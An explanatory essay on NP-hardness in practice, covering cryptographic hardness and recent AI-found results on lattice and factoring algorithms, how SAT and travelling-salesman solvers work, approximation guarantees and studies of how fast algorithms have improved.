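Much of the support for that belief comes from how well encryption has held up. Fortnow argued in 2022 that it has done so because cryptographers choose the problem. They design it to be hard, and then other specialists spend years attacking it. Problems from industry or nature are usually not the hardest of their kind, so a clever method has more to exploit.

Decades of this effort have gone into factoring and have produced much faster algorithms. Trying every possible factor of the 250-digit number from 2020 would have taken on the order of 10¹²⁵ divisions. The General Number Field Sieve, the best published method for large numbers, needed only the 10²⁰ or so steps mentioned above. But the work it requires grows steeply with the size of the number. If we extrapolate its usual running-time formula, ignoring smaller terms, factoring a 2,048-bit key would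 take about 200 billion times the work of that 829-bit record, or some 600 trillion years on one processor core.

Cryptography provides good evidence that people can make hard puzzles. It is weaker evidence about how hard it is to find better algorithms in general, because nobody designs a scheduling problem or a chip layout to be hard to solve. The codes in use are also a selected sample, because cryptographers drop a proposed code when someone breaks it.

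### Fortnow's Optiland

None of Impagliazzo's worlds has both fast solutions to all NP problems and secure codes that depend on hard problems. Fortnow suggested in 2022 that we might be getting most of the benefits of both anyway, and he called the world we were heading toward "Optiland".

In 2009, Lance Fortnow imagined what a fast algorithm for every NP problem would do for machine learning. It could find the smallest circuit that fits a set of data, and the simplest explanation often predicts well. Computers would then be far better at recognising images, translating languages and forecasting the weather. By 2022, neural networks could do much of this, although training adjusts only the weights in a fixed structure and is unlikely to find the smallest circuit. Solvers for NP-complete problems had also improved a great deal. Machines played chess and go better than any human, even though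 P = NP alone would not provide a perfect player. Successful attacks on encryption still usually exploited bad software or human error.

Fortnow also noted that neural networks were poor at multiplying large numbers and at handling inputs unlike their training data. He thought that software able to fill in the details of his informal proofs and verify them was a long way off. Such software is now much closer, as the computer-checked proofs of VP ≠ VNP show.

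In his post of 4 November 2026 on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog, he treats the new AI mathematics as another step towards Optiland. He opens with a joke from 2000 about what someone who proved P = NP would win from the Clay Institute. The joke works because a practical algorithm for NP would also find proofs for the institute's other prize problems, if those proofs were not too long.

Optiland is compatible with Cryptomania, because the problems people want solved may be easy in practice while the ones used in codes stay hard. Optiland offers no guarantees, though, and the codes have to remain secure. In 2022, Fortnow did not expect machine learning ever to break cryptographic protocols, but he was writing about programs that learn from data, before AI models could do research in mathematics.

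### Faster in theory, slower at real sizes

A large enough quantum computer could factor quickly, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardised codes based on other problems. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattice problems, with results that its unreleased Claude models found. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm that is asymptotically faster than earlier methods on some of the problems behind the two standards.

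Anthropic wrote in its statement, reproduced in the newsletter thezvi, that the new method has an advantage only for keys much larger than those used in practice. At the key sizes in use, it is dramatically slower than existing methods. Anthropic also tried to extend it into a practical threat and could not.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, reached a similar conclusion. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* notes that even the best earlier attacks, which need far less computing power, are impractical. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports the panel's preliminary estimate that 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would not be enough to break even the smallest versions of the standards.

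The panel classes the algorithm as quasi-polynomial when the lattice problems grow in a certain way. As n grows, such a running time exceeds every fixed power of n but falls far below an exponential one. Suppose one algorithm takes 2^((log₂ n)³) steps and another takes 2^(n/2). The first is much slower when n is 512, taking 2⁷²⁹ steps against 2²⁵⁶, but much faster when n is 65,536, taking 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ against 2³²⁷⁶⁸.

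Even so, the result left Anthropic with less long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind both standards use, and more in unstructured ones, which the other three papers support. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the panel expects improvements to the attack soon but does not know whether they could ever make the real standards easier to break. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, welcomed the attempt. He told NPR, in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), that people would trust cryptography more if the best AI models tried to break it.

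Google's factoring result of 25 November is even further from practice. Number theorists describe the time needed to factor a number N as L[a, c], meaning exp(c·(ln N)^a·(ln ln N)^(1−a)). This is exponential in the number of digits when a is 1 and polynomial when a is 0. In 1992, Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance proved that a randomised algorithm can factor in L[1/2, 1] steps on average, ignoring smaller terms. Google's Cogentic, a system of AI agents based on Gemini 4, lowered a to 1/3. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) gives the new value of c as 105.

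That constant makes a great difference. For a 2,048-bit number, the 1992 formula gives about 10⁴⁴ steps and the new one more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰, whereas trying every possible factor would take about 10³⁰⁸. The new guarantee is better than the 1992 one only for numbers at least 60 trillion bits long. The General Number Field Sieve already appears to run with a = 1/3 and a small constant, but its analysis depends on unproved assumptions. Google improved what mathematicians can guarantee, but did not make any RSA key faster to factor.

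Even a polynomial-time factoring algorithm might not break RSA. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* considers a hypothetical one that takes n¹⁰ steps for an n-bit number. A 2,048-bit key would need about 1.3 × 10³³ steps, or 41 million years on a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second. The existing sieve needs about 10³⁵ steps by a rough formula, so the new algorithm would reduce the work only about a hundredfold. Knodel (2026) similarly argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that the effect of P = NP on codes would depend on how efficient the algorithm was.

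### Advances at real sizes

Attacks can also get cheaper without any new theory. In September 2026 Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number, with the existing sieve. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that Lu moved the heavy calculations to graphics processors and that AI coding agents helped write and tune the software. The computation took about two weeks and cost roughly $414,000. Lu estimates that its most expensive stage cost a tenth of what it would have with the best earlier public methods. The exponent in the sieve's running time did not change, and 2,048-bit keys are still far too large to factor.

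A better algorithm can matter at real sizes too. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, published in July 2026, describes how Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that halves the effective key strength of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme not yet in use. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, so halving it reduces the number of trials needed to its square root. For a code with 128 bits of strength, for example, the number would fall from 3.4 × 10³⁸ to 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Ten thousand machines, each making a billion trials a second, could finish that many in about three weeks.

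### The weaknesses the labs did not publish

In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now.

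The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the US National Security Agency used stronger language earlier that week, calling the discoveries a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. The wording may differ partly because codes take time to replace. A government memo from June gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, and until 2035 for the rest.

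The New York Times reported that the agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies replied in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

Without the details, outsiders cannot tell how much these findings reduce the computation needed for an attack on keys of the usual size. The early migration suggests that the companies take them more seriously than they would a purely asymptotic result. Optiland has survived so far, in that nobody has publicly broken a widely used code at full strength, but Fortnow's confidence in the codes now looks too high. Years of human failure to find a shortcut turned out to be an unreliable guide to whether one exists, as they were for 3SUM.

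A weakness in one family of codes would not show that we live in Algorithmica or Heuristica, since other one-way functions could survive. Even if every public-key system were broken, we could still live in Minicrypt. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued in July that AI had become good at attacking codes at about the best possible time, because the world was already replacing its public-key systems. He made an exception for the cases where AI undermines all the hard problems or we live in Minicrypt.

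The review panel recommends combining codes that rest on different mathematics, so that a single discovery does not break them all, and designing systems so that one code can quickly be replaced with another. It also asks AI companies to report which systems their models failed to break and how much effort each attempt took. Those reports would give cryptographers better evidence of hardness than the fact that people have not yet found an attack.

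## How NP-hard problems are solved in practice

Many problems that engineers have to solve are NP-hard, such as planning delivery routes or proving that a chip can never reach a forbidden state. Programs solve a large share of them, sometimes with millions of variables, by exploiting features of the input or by returning an answer that may not be the best. The same programs can fail on formulas with only a few hundred variables.

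### Guess, propagate, learn, jump back

Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. A formula with six variables and five clauses is enough to show how it works:

(not a or not c or d) and (not a or not c or e) and (not d or not e) and (not b or f) and (c or e)

The solver guesses that a is true, which forces nothing, and then guesses that b is true. Now (not b or f) can only hold if f is true, so the solver sets f to true. This step is called propagation. The solver then guesses that c is true. The first clause forces d to be true, and the second forces e to be true. This makes (not d or not e) false, which is called a conflict.

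A CDCL solver works out what caused the violation before undoing any guesses, whereas a simple search would just undo the last guess and carry on. The violated clause is (not d or not e), and e was true because of the clause (not a or not c or e). Together these two clauses imply (not a or not c or not d). Combining that with the first clause, which forced d, leaves (not a or not c). The solver adds this learned clause to the formula. It follows from the original clauses, so it removes no solutions, and it rules out 16 of the 64 possible assignments.

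The learned clause does not contain b, so the guess about b played no part in the conflict. The solver jumps back to the point just after it guessed a, dropping its guesses about b and c. Since a is true, the learned clause forces c to be false. Then e must be true and d false. The solver guesses again that b is true, which forces f to be true, and all five clauses hold. In a large formula, there may be thousands of irrelevant guesses between a and c. Without the learned clause, the solver could repeat the same mistake under many combinations of those guesses.

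In the combining step, called resolution, the solver infers (X or Y) from (X or v) and (Y or not v). If it derives an empty clause, the formula has no solution, and the list of learned clauses is a proof that another program can check, though the proof can be extremely long.

The best solvers add other methods to this loop. *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026) describes a solver that also looks for symmetries, solves any linear equations hidden in the formula, and runs a few threads of local search. Local search repeatedly changes a complete assignment to try to satisfy more clauses.

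### What solvers manage in competition

The SAT Competition gives each solver 5,000 seconds per formula in its main track. In 2025 the winner solved 327 of 400 formulas (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, 2025). An answer of "unsatisfiable" counted only if a separate program could check the proof. According to a table in *Unsat Core Prediction through Polarity-Aware Representation Learning over Clause-Literal Hypergraphs* (2026), the median formula had 24,367 variables and 259,340 clauses, and the largest had 117 million variables. The number of possible assignments for the median formula has more than 7,300 digits. Programs ran out of memory while reading some of the huge formulas, before they could start solving them.

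These results probably understate how well solvers do in everyday use, because the organisers look for difficult formulas. In 2020 they discarded every new formula that an older standard solver could solve within ten minutes, which removed 248 of the 1,260 submissions (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021, *SAT Competition 2020*).

SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that the 2026 main-track winner solved 276 formulas on a single processor core. The best 32-core solver solved 300 with 1,000 seconds for each, and an 800-core system solved 301 with 200 seconds for each. The 800-core system had five times as much total processor time per formula as the 32-core solver but solved only one more. Coordinating 800 cores wastes some of that time, but exponential growth in the work would also limit the gain. If each extra variable doubles the work, five times the computing power is enough for only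 two more variables.

### A shortest walk to 81,998 bars

A similar mix of clever search and proof has solved very large travelling salesman problems. University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* presents the largest road-map problem solved exactly so far. The tour takes 178 days to walk, and no other order of the bars would shorten the estimated time by even one second. University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* reports that a slightly larger problem, with points from a chip design, was solved in 2005–06.

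The Washington Post once wrote that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. That is about right for a program that tries every route, since there are 2.6 × 10¹⁹ routes and checking a billion per second would take about 800 years. For the Korean bars, the number of routes has 367,309 digits.

Finding the tour was the quick part of the project. University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports that within an hour of receiving the data, Helsgaun had a tour 0.09 per cent longer than the shortest. The next day he combined 47 tours into one that later proved to be optimal. The whole project, including the proof, took three months and about 44 years of processor time.

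The proof relies on a lower bound on the length of any tour. Suppose there are three stops in one town and three in another, with one minute between stops in the same town and ten minutes between towns. The program gives every link a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the tour uses the link. Allowing fractions makes the problem much easier. The numbers on the links at each stop must add up to 2, because a tour enters and leaves each stop once. The shortest solution is two separate loops, one around each town, which take six minutes in total but don't form a tour.

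The program therefore requires the numbers on the links between the towns to add up to at least 2, as they do in every real tour. All the numbers together add up to 6, so at least 2 of those 6 units take ten minutes each and the rest take at least one minute each, for a total of at least 24 minutes. A tour that crosses between the towns twice takes exactly 24 minutes, so it is the shortest possible.

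Such rules are called cutting planes. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues trace the method to a 1954 proof for 49 cities. When new rules stop helping, the program picks a link and splits the problem into two subproblems, one for tours that use the link and one for tours that don't. The Korean problem needed 2,121 subproblems, whereas an earlier tour of 49,687 British pubs needed 557,271. The Waterloo team had deliberately spent more time on each subproblem, but could not rule out that they had been lucky with this input.

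### Structure in the input

Some large inputs can be solved quickly because their difficulty depends mainly on one small number. Suppose planners want to know whether guards at 20 of a city's 10,000 junctions can watch all its roads. There are about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways to choose 20 junctions. But every road needs a guard on at least one of its two ends, so a program can pick an unwatched road, try a guard at each end in turn, and repeat with the roads still unwatched. With 20 guards, it has to try at most 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million.

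For k guards, the running time is 2ᵏ times a polynomial in the size of the city, so it grows exponentially only with the number of guards. Problems with this kind of algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable. Finding 20 people who all know one another in a network of 10,000 looks similar, but nobody has found such an algorithm for it, and most theorists expect none exists.

SAT formulas can have a small hard part too. A backdoor is a set of variables that makes the rest of the formula solvable by a fast method once those variables have values. In 2003, Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman reported a formula for a logistics problem that had 6,783 variables and a backdoor of only 12. Knowing those 12 variables would leave at most 4,096 easy cases to check. However, *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) notes that industrial formulas often have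 large backdoors, and that backdoor size is only weakly related to solving time.

A program can also exploit what a formula is about. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had an AI coding agent write separate solvers for 189 families of formulas, for an average of $37 each. The solver for a family about placing rooks on a chessboard recognises the chessboard in the clauses and shows that there are more rooks than rows. The specialised solvers were tested on formulas held back from the agent, with scores that combine speed, including the time for checking proofs, with a penalty for unsolved formulas. Their scores were on average five times better than those of the best of four competition winners. They used only known algorithms.

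Specialist solvers can easily lose their advantage. In one family, the test set included a formula with renamed variables and reordered clauses, unlike any example the agent had seen. The specialist scored about 10,000 times worse than the general solver on that family. Without that formula, it scored 14 times better, before checking time.

### Approximation with a guarantee

For some NP-hard problems, a polynomial-time algorithm can get as close to the best answer as the user likes. In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to pack the most valuable collection within a weight limit. One exact method builds a table of the lightest way to reach each possible total value. This table becomes enormous if the values are large numbers, so the approximate method rounds the values.

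Suppose there are 100 items, each light enough to pack on its own, and the most valuable is worth $1 million. Rounding every value down to a multiple of $100 loses less than $100 per item, or $10,000 in total. The best collection is worth at least $1 million, so the loss is below 1 per cent. The rounded values can add up to at most a million different totals, so filling in the table takes about 100 million steps, whereas there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible collections. Reducing the error to 0.1 per cent takes ten times as long.

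Max-Cut is harder to approximate than some other NP-hard problems. The task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Assigning each point to a group by coin toss puts half of the links between the groups on average. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an algorithm that achieves at least 0.878 of the maximum on average.

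Their algorithm replaces each point with an arrow of length 1 in a space with many dimensions. Each link gets a score of (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between its two arrows, so opposite arrows score 1 and identical ones score 0. A computer can find arrows with essentially the highest total score in polynomial time. The highest total is at least the number of links in the best cut, because pointing one group's arrows up and the other group's down gives a total equal to the number of links cut. The algorithm then splits the space in half at random through the centre and puts the arrows on each side into different groups.

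The slice separates two arrows with probability θ/180°, where θ is the angle between them. At the worst angle, about 134 degrees, this probability is 0.744 and the link's score is 0.847, a ratio of 0.878. In a ring of five points, the highest-scoring arrangement has neighbouring arrows 144 degrees apart and a total score of 4.52. The random slice cuts four of the five links on average, which is the most any division can cut.

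Beyond a certain accuracy, approximation can be as hard as finding the exact answer:

| Problem | Polynomial-time guarantee | NP-hard to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | Any share below 100 per cent | The exact maximum |
| Max-Cut | 87.8 per cent of the maximum | Any larger fixed share |
| Satisfying clauses with exactly three variables | 87.5 per cent of the clauses | Any larger fixed share, even for satisfiable formulas |
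| Guarding every road | Twice the minimum | 1.99 times the minimum |
| Round trip with arbitrary distances | No fixed multiple of the minimum, unless P = NP | Any fixed multiple of the minimum |

The limits for Max-Cut and guards rest on the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

The last row has a short proof. Deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every point once and uses only its links is NP-complete. A network of 100 points can be turned into a tour problem by setting the distance between linked points to 1 and between all others to 1,000,000. If the round trip exists, the shortest tour has length 100, and otherwise every tour is longer than 1,000,000. An algorithm that always came within 1,000 times the minimum would tell the two cases apart. The problem is easier with real distances, because a direct route is never longer than a detour. For such distances, a polynomial-time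 algorithm from the 1970s finds a tour at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest.

### A little noise

The lower bounds for the Korean tour came from linear programming, which finds the best values for a set of quantities subject to linear rules. The usual tool is the simplex method. The allowed solutions form a many-sided shape, and the method moves from corner to corner, improving the result as it goes. It normally finishes quickly. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed inputs with n variables on which a standard version visits all 2ⁿ corners. With 50 variables and a million corners a second, that takes 36 years. (Linear programming itself is in P, thanks to other algorithms.)

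In 2001, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng used smoothed analysis to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice despite its poor worst case. They showed that if a small random error is added to every number in any input, even the worst one, a version of the method takes a polynomial number of steps on average, although the polynomial grows as the errors shrink. Bad inputs such as Klee and Minty's depend on precisely chosen numbers, which the errors change. The original bound involved the 86th power of the number of constraints, far too large to predict actual running times, but later proofs reduced this to a power of the logarithm.

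Smoothed analysis suits data with measurement errors but is less suited to SAT, where a clause cannot be slightly wrong. René Beier and Berthold Vöcking showed that random errors also make knapsack problems easy on average, but that the travelling salesman problem stays hard unless every NP problem has a fast randomised algorithm. Random errors in the walking times therefore don't explain why the Korean tour could be solved.

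### Good enough, without a guarantee

A heuristic for the travelling salesman problem can start with any tour and repeatedly replace a few links with shorter ones until no small change helps. Helsgaun's program is an elaborate version of this method, but there is no guarantee in advance that it will do well on a new set of cities.

Even when an algorithm gives no guarantee in advance, it is sometimes possible to prove afterwards that its solution is close to optimal. Nobody knows the shortest tour of 1,904,711 cities and towns around the world, but a lower bound computed in 2007 shows that Helsgaun's best tour is at most 0.0471 per cent longer than the shortest, according to the University of Waterloo.

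### Where solvers fail

The pigeonhole formulas are a famous case where solvers based on conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) fail. They state that 11 pigeons fit into 10 holes with no two sharing, and likewise for larger numbers. The 11-pigeon formula has 110 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon and a hole, and 561 clauses. A person can see by counting that the pigeons don't fit, but in 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution proofs of this fact grow exponentially with the number of holes. Clause learning works by resolution, so a pure CDCL solver takes exponential time on these formulas however well it guesses.

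Haken's theorem limits one method, and the same problem is easy for others. The rook solver, for example, can use a counting argument. Similarly, parity constraints, which require an odd or even number of variables to be true, can force CDCL to produce exponentially long proofs, while the schoolbook method for solving linear equations handles them in polynomial time. On one family of parity formulas, Green and colleagues' specialized solver scored about 323,000 times better than the best general solver. Even when a short resolution proof exists, finding one is NP-hard in general.

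Random 3-SAT formulas have no obvious structure to exploit. A formula with few clauses per variable usually has many solutions, and in one with very many, contradictions tend to appear quickly. The hardest formulas typically have about 4.27 clauses per variable, the ratio at which roughly half of formulas are satisfiable. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026) reports that the hard formulas in one standard collection have only 200 to 400 variables, and that the ratio was lowered slightly to generate formulas with thousands of variables.

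Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that resolution proofs of unsatisfiability are almost always exponentially long for random formulas with enough clauses. Satisfiable formulas can be much easier. In 2002, Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced a method from statistical physics that can solve random formulas with a million variables and 4.2 clauses per variable, but it cannot prove that a formula has no solution.

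### What theory does not explain

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, has long argued that worst-case theory is a poor guide to practice. In a 2016 letter, quoted in *Waves, Hazards, and Guesses* (2016), he objected to "the questionable identification of P with efficiently solvable". One of his examples was graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. László Babai had just found a much faster worst-case algorithm for it, but existing programs already solved almost every real case, and Babai did not expect his algorithm to compete with them. Vardi also distrusted lower bounds that assumed Strong ETH, and said he would rather bet on better algorithms. The usual form of Strong ETH has since been refuted, so he was right about that assumption.

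Vardi later helped to measure how a solver behaves as industrial problems grow. In *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) generated 100 formulas from each of 766 hardware-verification problems. Solving the first formula shows whether a circuit can go wrong within one step, the second within two, and so on up to 100. Solving time grew roughly linearly for 333 problems, polynomially for 268 and exponentially for 148, while the growth rate was unclear for 17. They had switched off some of the solver's usual simplifications, so a full solver might do better. Even so, solving time grew exponentially for about a fifth of these engineering problems, which suggests that the worst case matters in practice as well as in theory.

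The usual explanations, including the number of clauses per variable, did not separate the easy problems from the hard ones. A suitable algorithm could use treewidth, a measure of how tangled the connections between variables are, to solve all of these problems in linear time, but the CDCL solver took exponential time on some of them. Loosely connected communities of variables, another popular explanation for why industrial formulas are easy, were equally pronounced in the linear and exponential cases.

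Singh and colleagues proposed a different explanation, based on a structure they call a proofdoor. A proofdoor divides an unsatisfiable formula into a sequence of chunks, with a summary after each one that contains everything the later chunks need. If the summaries are short and each chunk is simple enough, the whole formula has a resolution proof of polynomial length. Zhang and colleagues found that the solver usually built up small proofdoors on the linear problems, while the proofdoors they sampled on the exponential problems grew exponentially. Scrambling an easy formula led to larger proofdoors and slower solving.

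This is the most promising explanation so far, but it does not yet predict which problems will be easy. The theorem about solvers assumes an idealised program that makes the right guesses, and checking whether a formula has a proofdoor of a given size is itself NP-hard. Singh and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every family of formulas, whether its members have proofs of polynomial length.

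## Measurements of how fast algorithms have improved

No theorem establishes how much harder each successive improvement to an algorithm is to find, so researchers study past improvements instead. Some have counted improvements reported in textbooks, and others have compared the speed of old and new software. For AI, researchers estimate how much the computation needed to train a model of a given quality falls each year. The estimated rates of improvement range from zero to more than tenfold a year, partly because the studies measure different kinds of improvement.

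### Algorithms in textbooks

Sherry and Thompson (2021) reviewed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers for *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* to find out whether progress is typical or confined to a few famous cases. They grouped the algorithms into 113 families by the problem they solve. A new algorithm counted as an improvement only if it solved the problem exactly and its worst-case running time grew more slowly. The study therefore measures changes in exponents and jumps from exponential to polynomial time, and leaves out heuristics.

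One family of algorithms finds the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. Ulf Grenander proposed the problem in 1977 with a method that adds up every stretch separately, which takes about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Within two years Grenander had reduced this to n² and Michael Shamos to n·log n. In 1982 Jay Kadane found a method that takes only n steps. It reads the list once and keeps track of the largest sum that ends at the current number. At each new number, it either adds the number to that sum or starts again from the number alone, whichever gives more. For a million numbers, at a billion steps a second, the running time fell from 32 years to a thousandth of a second in five years. The exponent can't fall any further, because an algorithm has to read the whole list.

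Few families did so well. Nearly half showed little or no improvement, while 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average, typically because a polynomial algorithm replaced an exponential one. Sherry and Thompson compared these rates with the growth in processor speed on a standard benchmark between 1978 and 2017:

| Input size | Improvement of the median family | Families that improved faster than hardware |
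|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 per cent a year | 18 per cent |
| 1 million | 15 per cent a year | 30 per cent |
| 1 billion | 28 per cent a year | 43 per cent |

Over 50 years, an improvement of 6 per cent a year makes an algorithm about 18 times faster, and 28 per cent a year makes it about 230,000 times faster. The rates rise with input size, as expected when the exponents in running times fall. The better algorithms for finding the nearest of many stored points, for example, are about 15 times faster with 100 points and 4 million times faster with 100 million.

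P ≠ NP could have ruled out some of these improvements. About 31 per cent of the families started with an algorithm that took exponential time or longer, and if P ≠ NP, the NP-complete problems among them will never have a polynomial-time algorithm. Only a finer assumption could rule out an improvement from n³ to a lower power. The APSP conjecture did this for shortest paths until Claude's algorithm refuted it.

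The families that did not improve are harder to interpret because some already had an optimal algorithm, some may be intractable, and others may have attracted little attention. Sherry and Thompson also gave a score of zero to any family that went from one exponential algorithm to another, since both are impractical for a million items. Under that rule, the progress on 3-SAT from 2ⁿ to 1.307ⁿ scores zero, although it makes a large difference at 100 variables.

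The sample may also overstate progress in the field. Textbook authors choose instructive problems, and a problem with several elegant algorithms is better teaching material than one on which nobody has made progress.

### Better exponents that nobody uses

A lower exponent helps only if the constant factor doesn't rise too much. Sherry and Thompson checked whether it had by counting steps, with constants included, for the first and last algorithm in 65 per cent of their families. The improvements were almost the same size as when constants were ignored, so in most of the families they could check, better exponents did not come with larger constants. They warn that the remaining families may be different, because a complicated algorithm's steps are harder to count and its constant is more likely to be large.

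Matrix multiplication is the standard exception. In 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published a method with an exponent of about 2.376, well below Strassen's 2.81, but Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation of it or its successors. Unlike Strassen's method, the later ones rely on identities that save time only for enormous blocks. If the constant factor were a million times Strassen's, the 1990 method would be faster only for matrices with more than about 80 trillion rows.

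Computer scientists call such methods galactic algorithms. Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm and Google's factoring algorithm are recent examples. A count of improved exponents would include them all, even though users would notice no change.

A polynomial algorithm can also be slow in practice for reasons other than its constant. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan used the ellipsoid method to prove that linear programming is in P. The method encloses the possible solutions in a stretched ball, cuts the ball in half, encloses the half that could still contain a solution in a smaller stretched ball, and repeats. According to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), no implementation has performed satisfactorily, despite serious attempts. Engineers kept using the simplex method, even though it takes exponential time in the worst case. But in 1984 Narendra Karmarkar found another polynomial algorithm that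 did work well in practice.

### Old SAT solvers on new machines

With heuristics, there is usually no exponent to compare, so the programs have to race. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, set solvers from 2016–2019 to work on a computer from 1999, and solvers from 1996–2003 on a computer from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 formulas. They also ran the old solvers on the old machine and the new solvers on the new one. The best solver of each generation solved this many formulas:

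| | Old solver | New solver |
|---|---|---|
| Computer from 1999 | 73 | 106 |
| Computer from 2019 | 93 | 195 |

New software on the old machine solved 106 formulas, while old software on the new machine solved 93. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware. Dividing the credit seems somewhat artificial, though, because the two improvements did more together than the sum of their separate gains. Old software on the old machine solved 73 formulas. The new machine alone added 20 and the new software alone added 33, but together they added 122.

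The results depend heavily on the choice of formulas. These came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, and developers had often tuned their solvers on them, so the collection probably favours the newer programs. But Fichte and colleagues left out recent, very large formulas that the old computer could not have handled, and these would have favoured the newer programs even more. Some old solvers were also missing, including BerkMin, a successful solver from the early 2000s that would no longer run on a modern system.

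No assumption about worst-case running time could have ruled out this progress, because the gains were on particular formulas and came with no guarantee for others. Haken's theorem does rule out solving the pigeonhole formulas quickly, but only for pure clause-learning solvers.

### Integer programming

The fastest long-run improvement in software for an NP-hard problem has been in integer programming, which is linear programming where some of the quantities must be whole numbers. An airline might use it to decide how many aircraft of each type to put on each route. Two commercial programs, CPLEX and Gurobi, have dominated the field, and their old versions still run, so researchers can compare old and new versions on the same machine.

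Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, report such a comparison on 1,892 problems. Speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years, a nearly 700,000-fold improvement that excludes gains from hardware. They consider this figure conservative because the test cut off any run that took too long. Early versions would have reached the limit more often, so the cutoff made them look faster than they were.

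A single new version accounted for almost a tenfold speed-up. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* reproduces a chart by Robert Bixby, one of the creators of both programs, in which this jump is labelled "Mining Theoretical Backlog". The programmers had added cutting planes, including a kind that Ralph Gomory invented in the 1950s. His idea was about four decades old by the time it made commercial software faster. The trend is therefore a risky guide to the future, since a backlog of unused theorems can run out.

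Some evidence suggests that progress has since slowed. Thorsten Koch and colleagues compared solvers from around 2001 and 2020. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites this and later work and puts the speed-up since the early 2000s at between a thousandfold and a millionfold, including gains from better hardware. If algorithms alone had kept doubling solver speed every 13 months, they would have made solvers about 360,000 times faster over 20 years. A thousandfold speed-up would therefore mean much slower progress than before, while a millionfold speed-up would not, though the test problems also differed.

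Integer programming software became hundreds of thousands of times faster, even though the problem is NP-hard and the solvers' worst-case running time remained exponential. P ≠ NP, if true, did not prevent this speedup.

### Training AI models with less computation

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that in many areas of computing, better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling computing power every one to two years. They estimated faster progress for language models, with the computation needed to train a model to a given quality falling by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8 a year.

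Newer AI models usually also use more computation, so an estimate of algorithmic progress has to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, so that a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family share a training recipe but differ in size, so comparing them shows how much capability increases with computation. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time computation grew by a factor of e, about 2.72.

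The best models were gaining a further 0.297 units a year that computation did not explain. To gain that much from computation alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times, as much computation. The central estimate is therefore that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. The result is very sensitive to the second step. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of four and the Llama 3.1 family a factor of 20, and Ho and colleagues put the full range at one (no progress) to 50.

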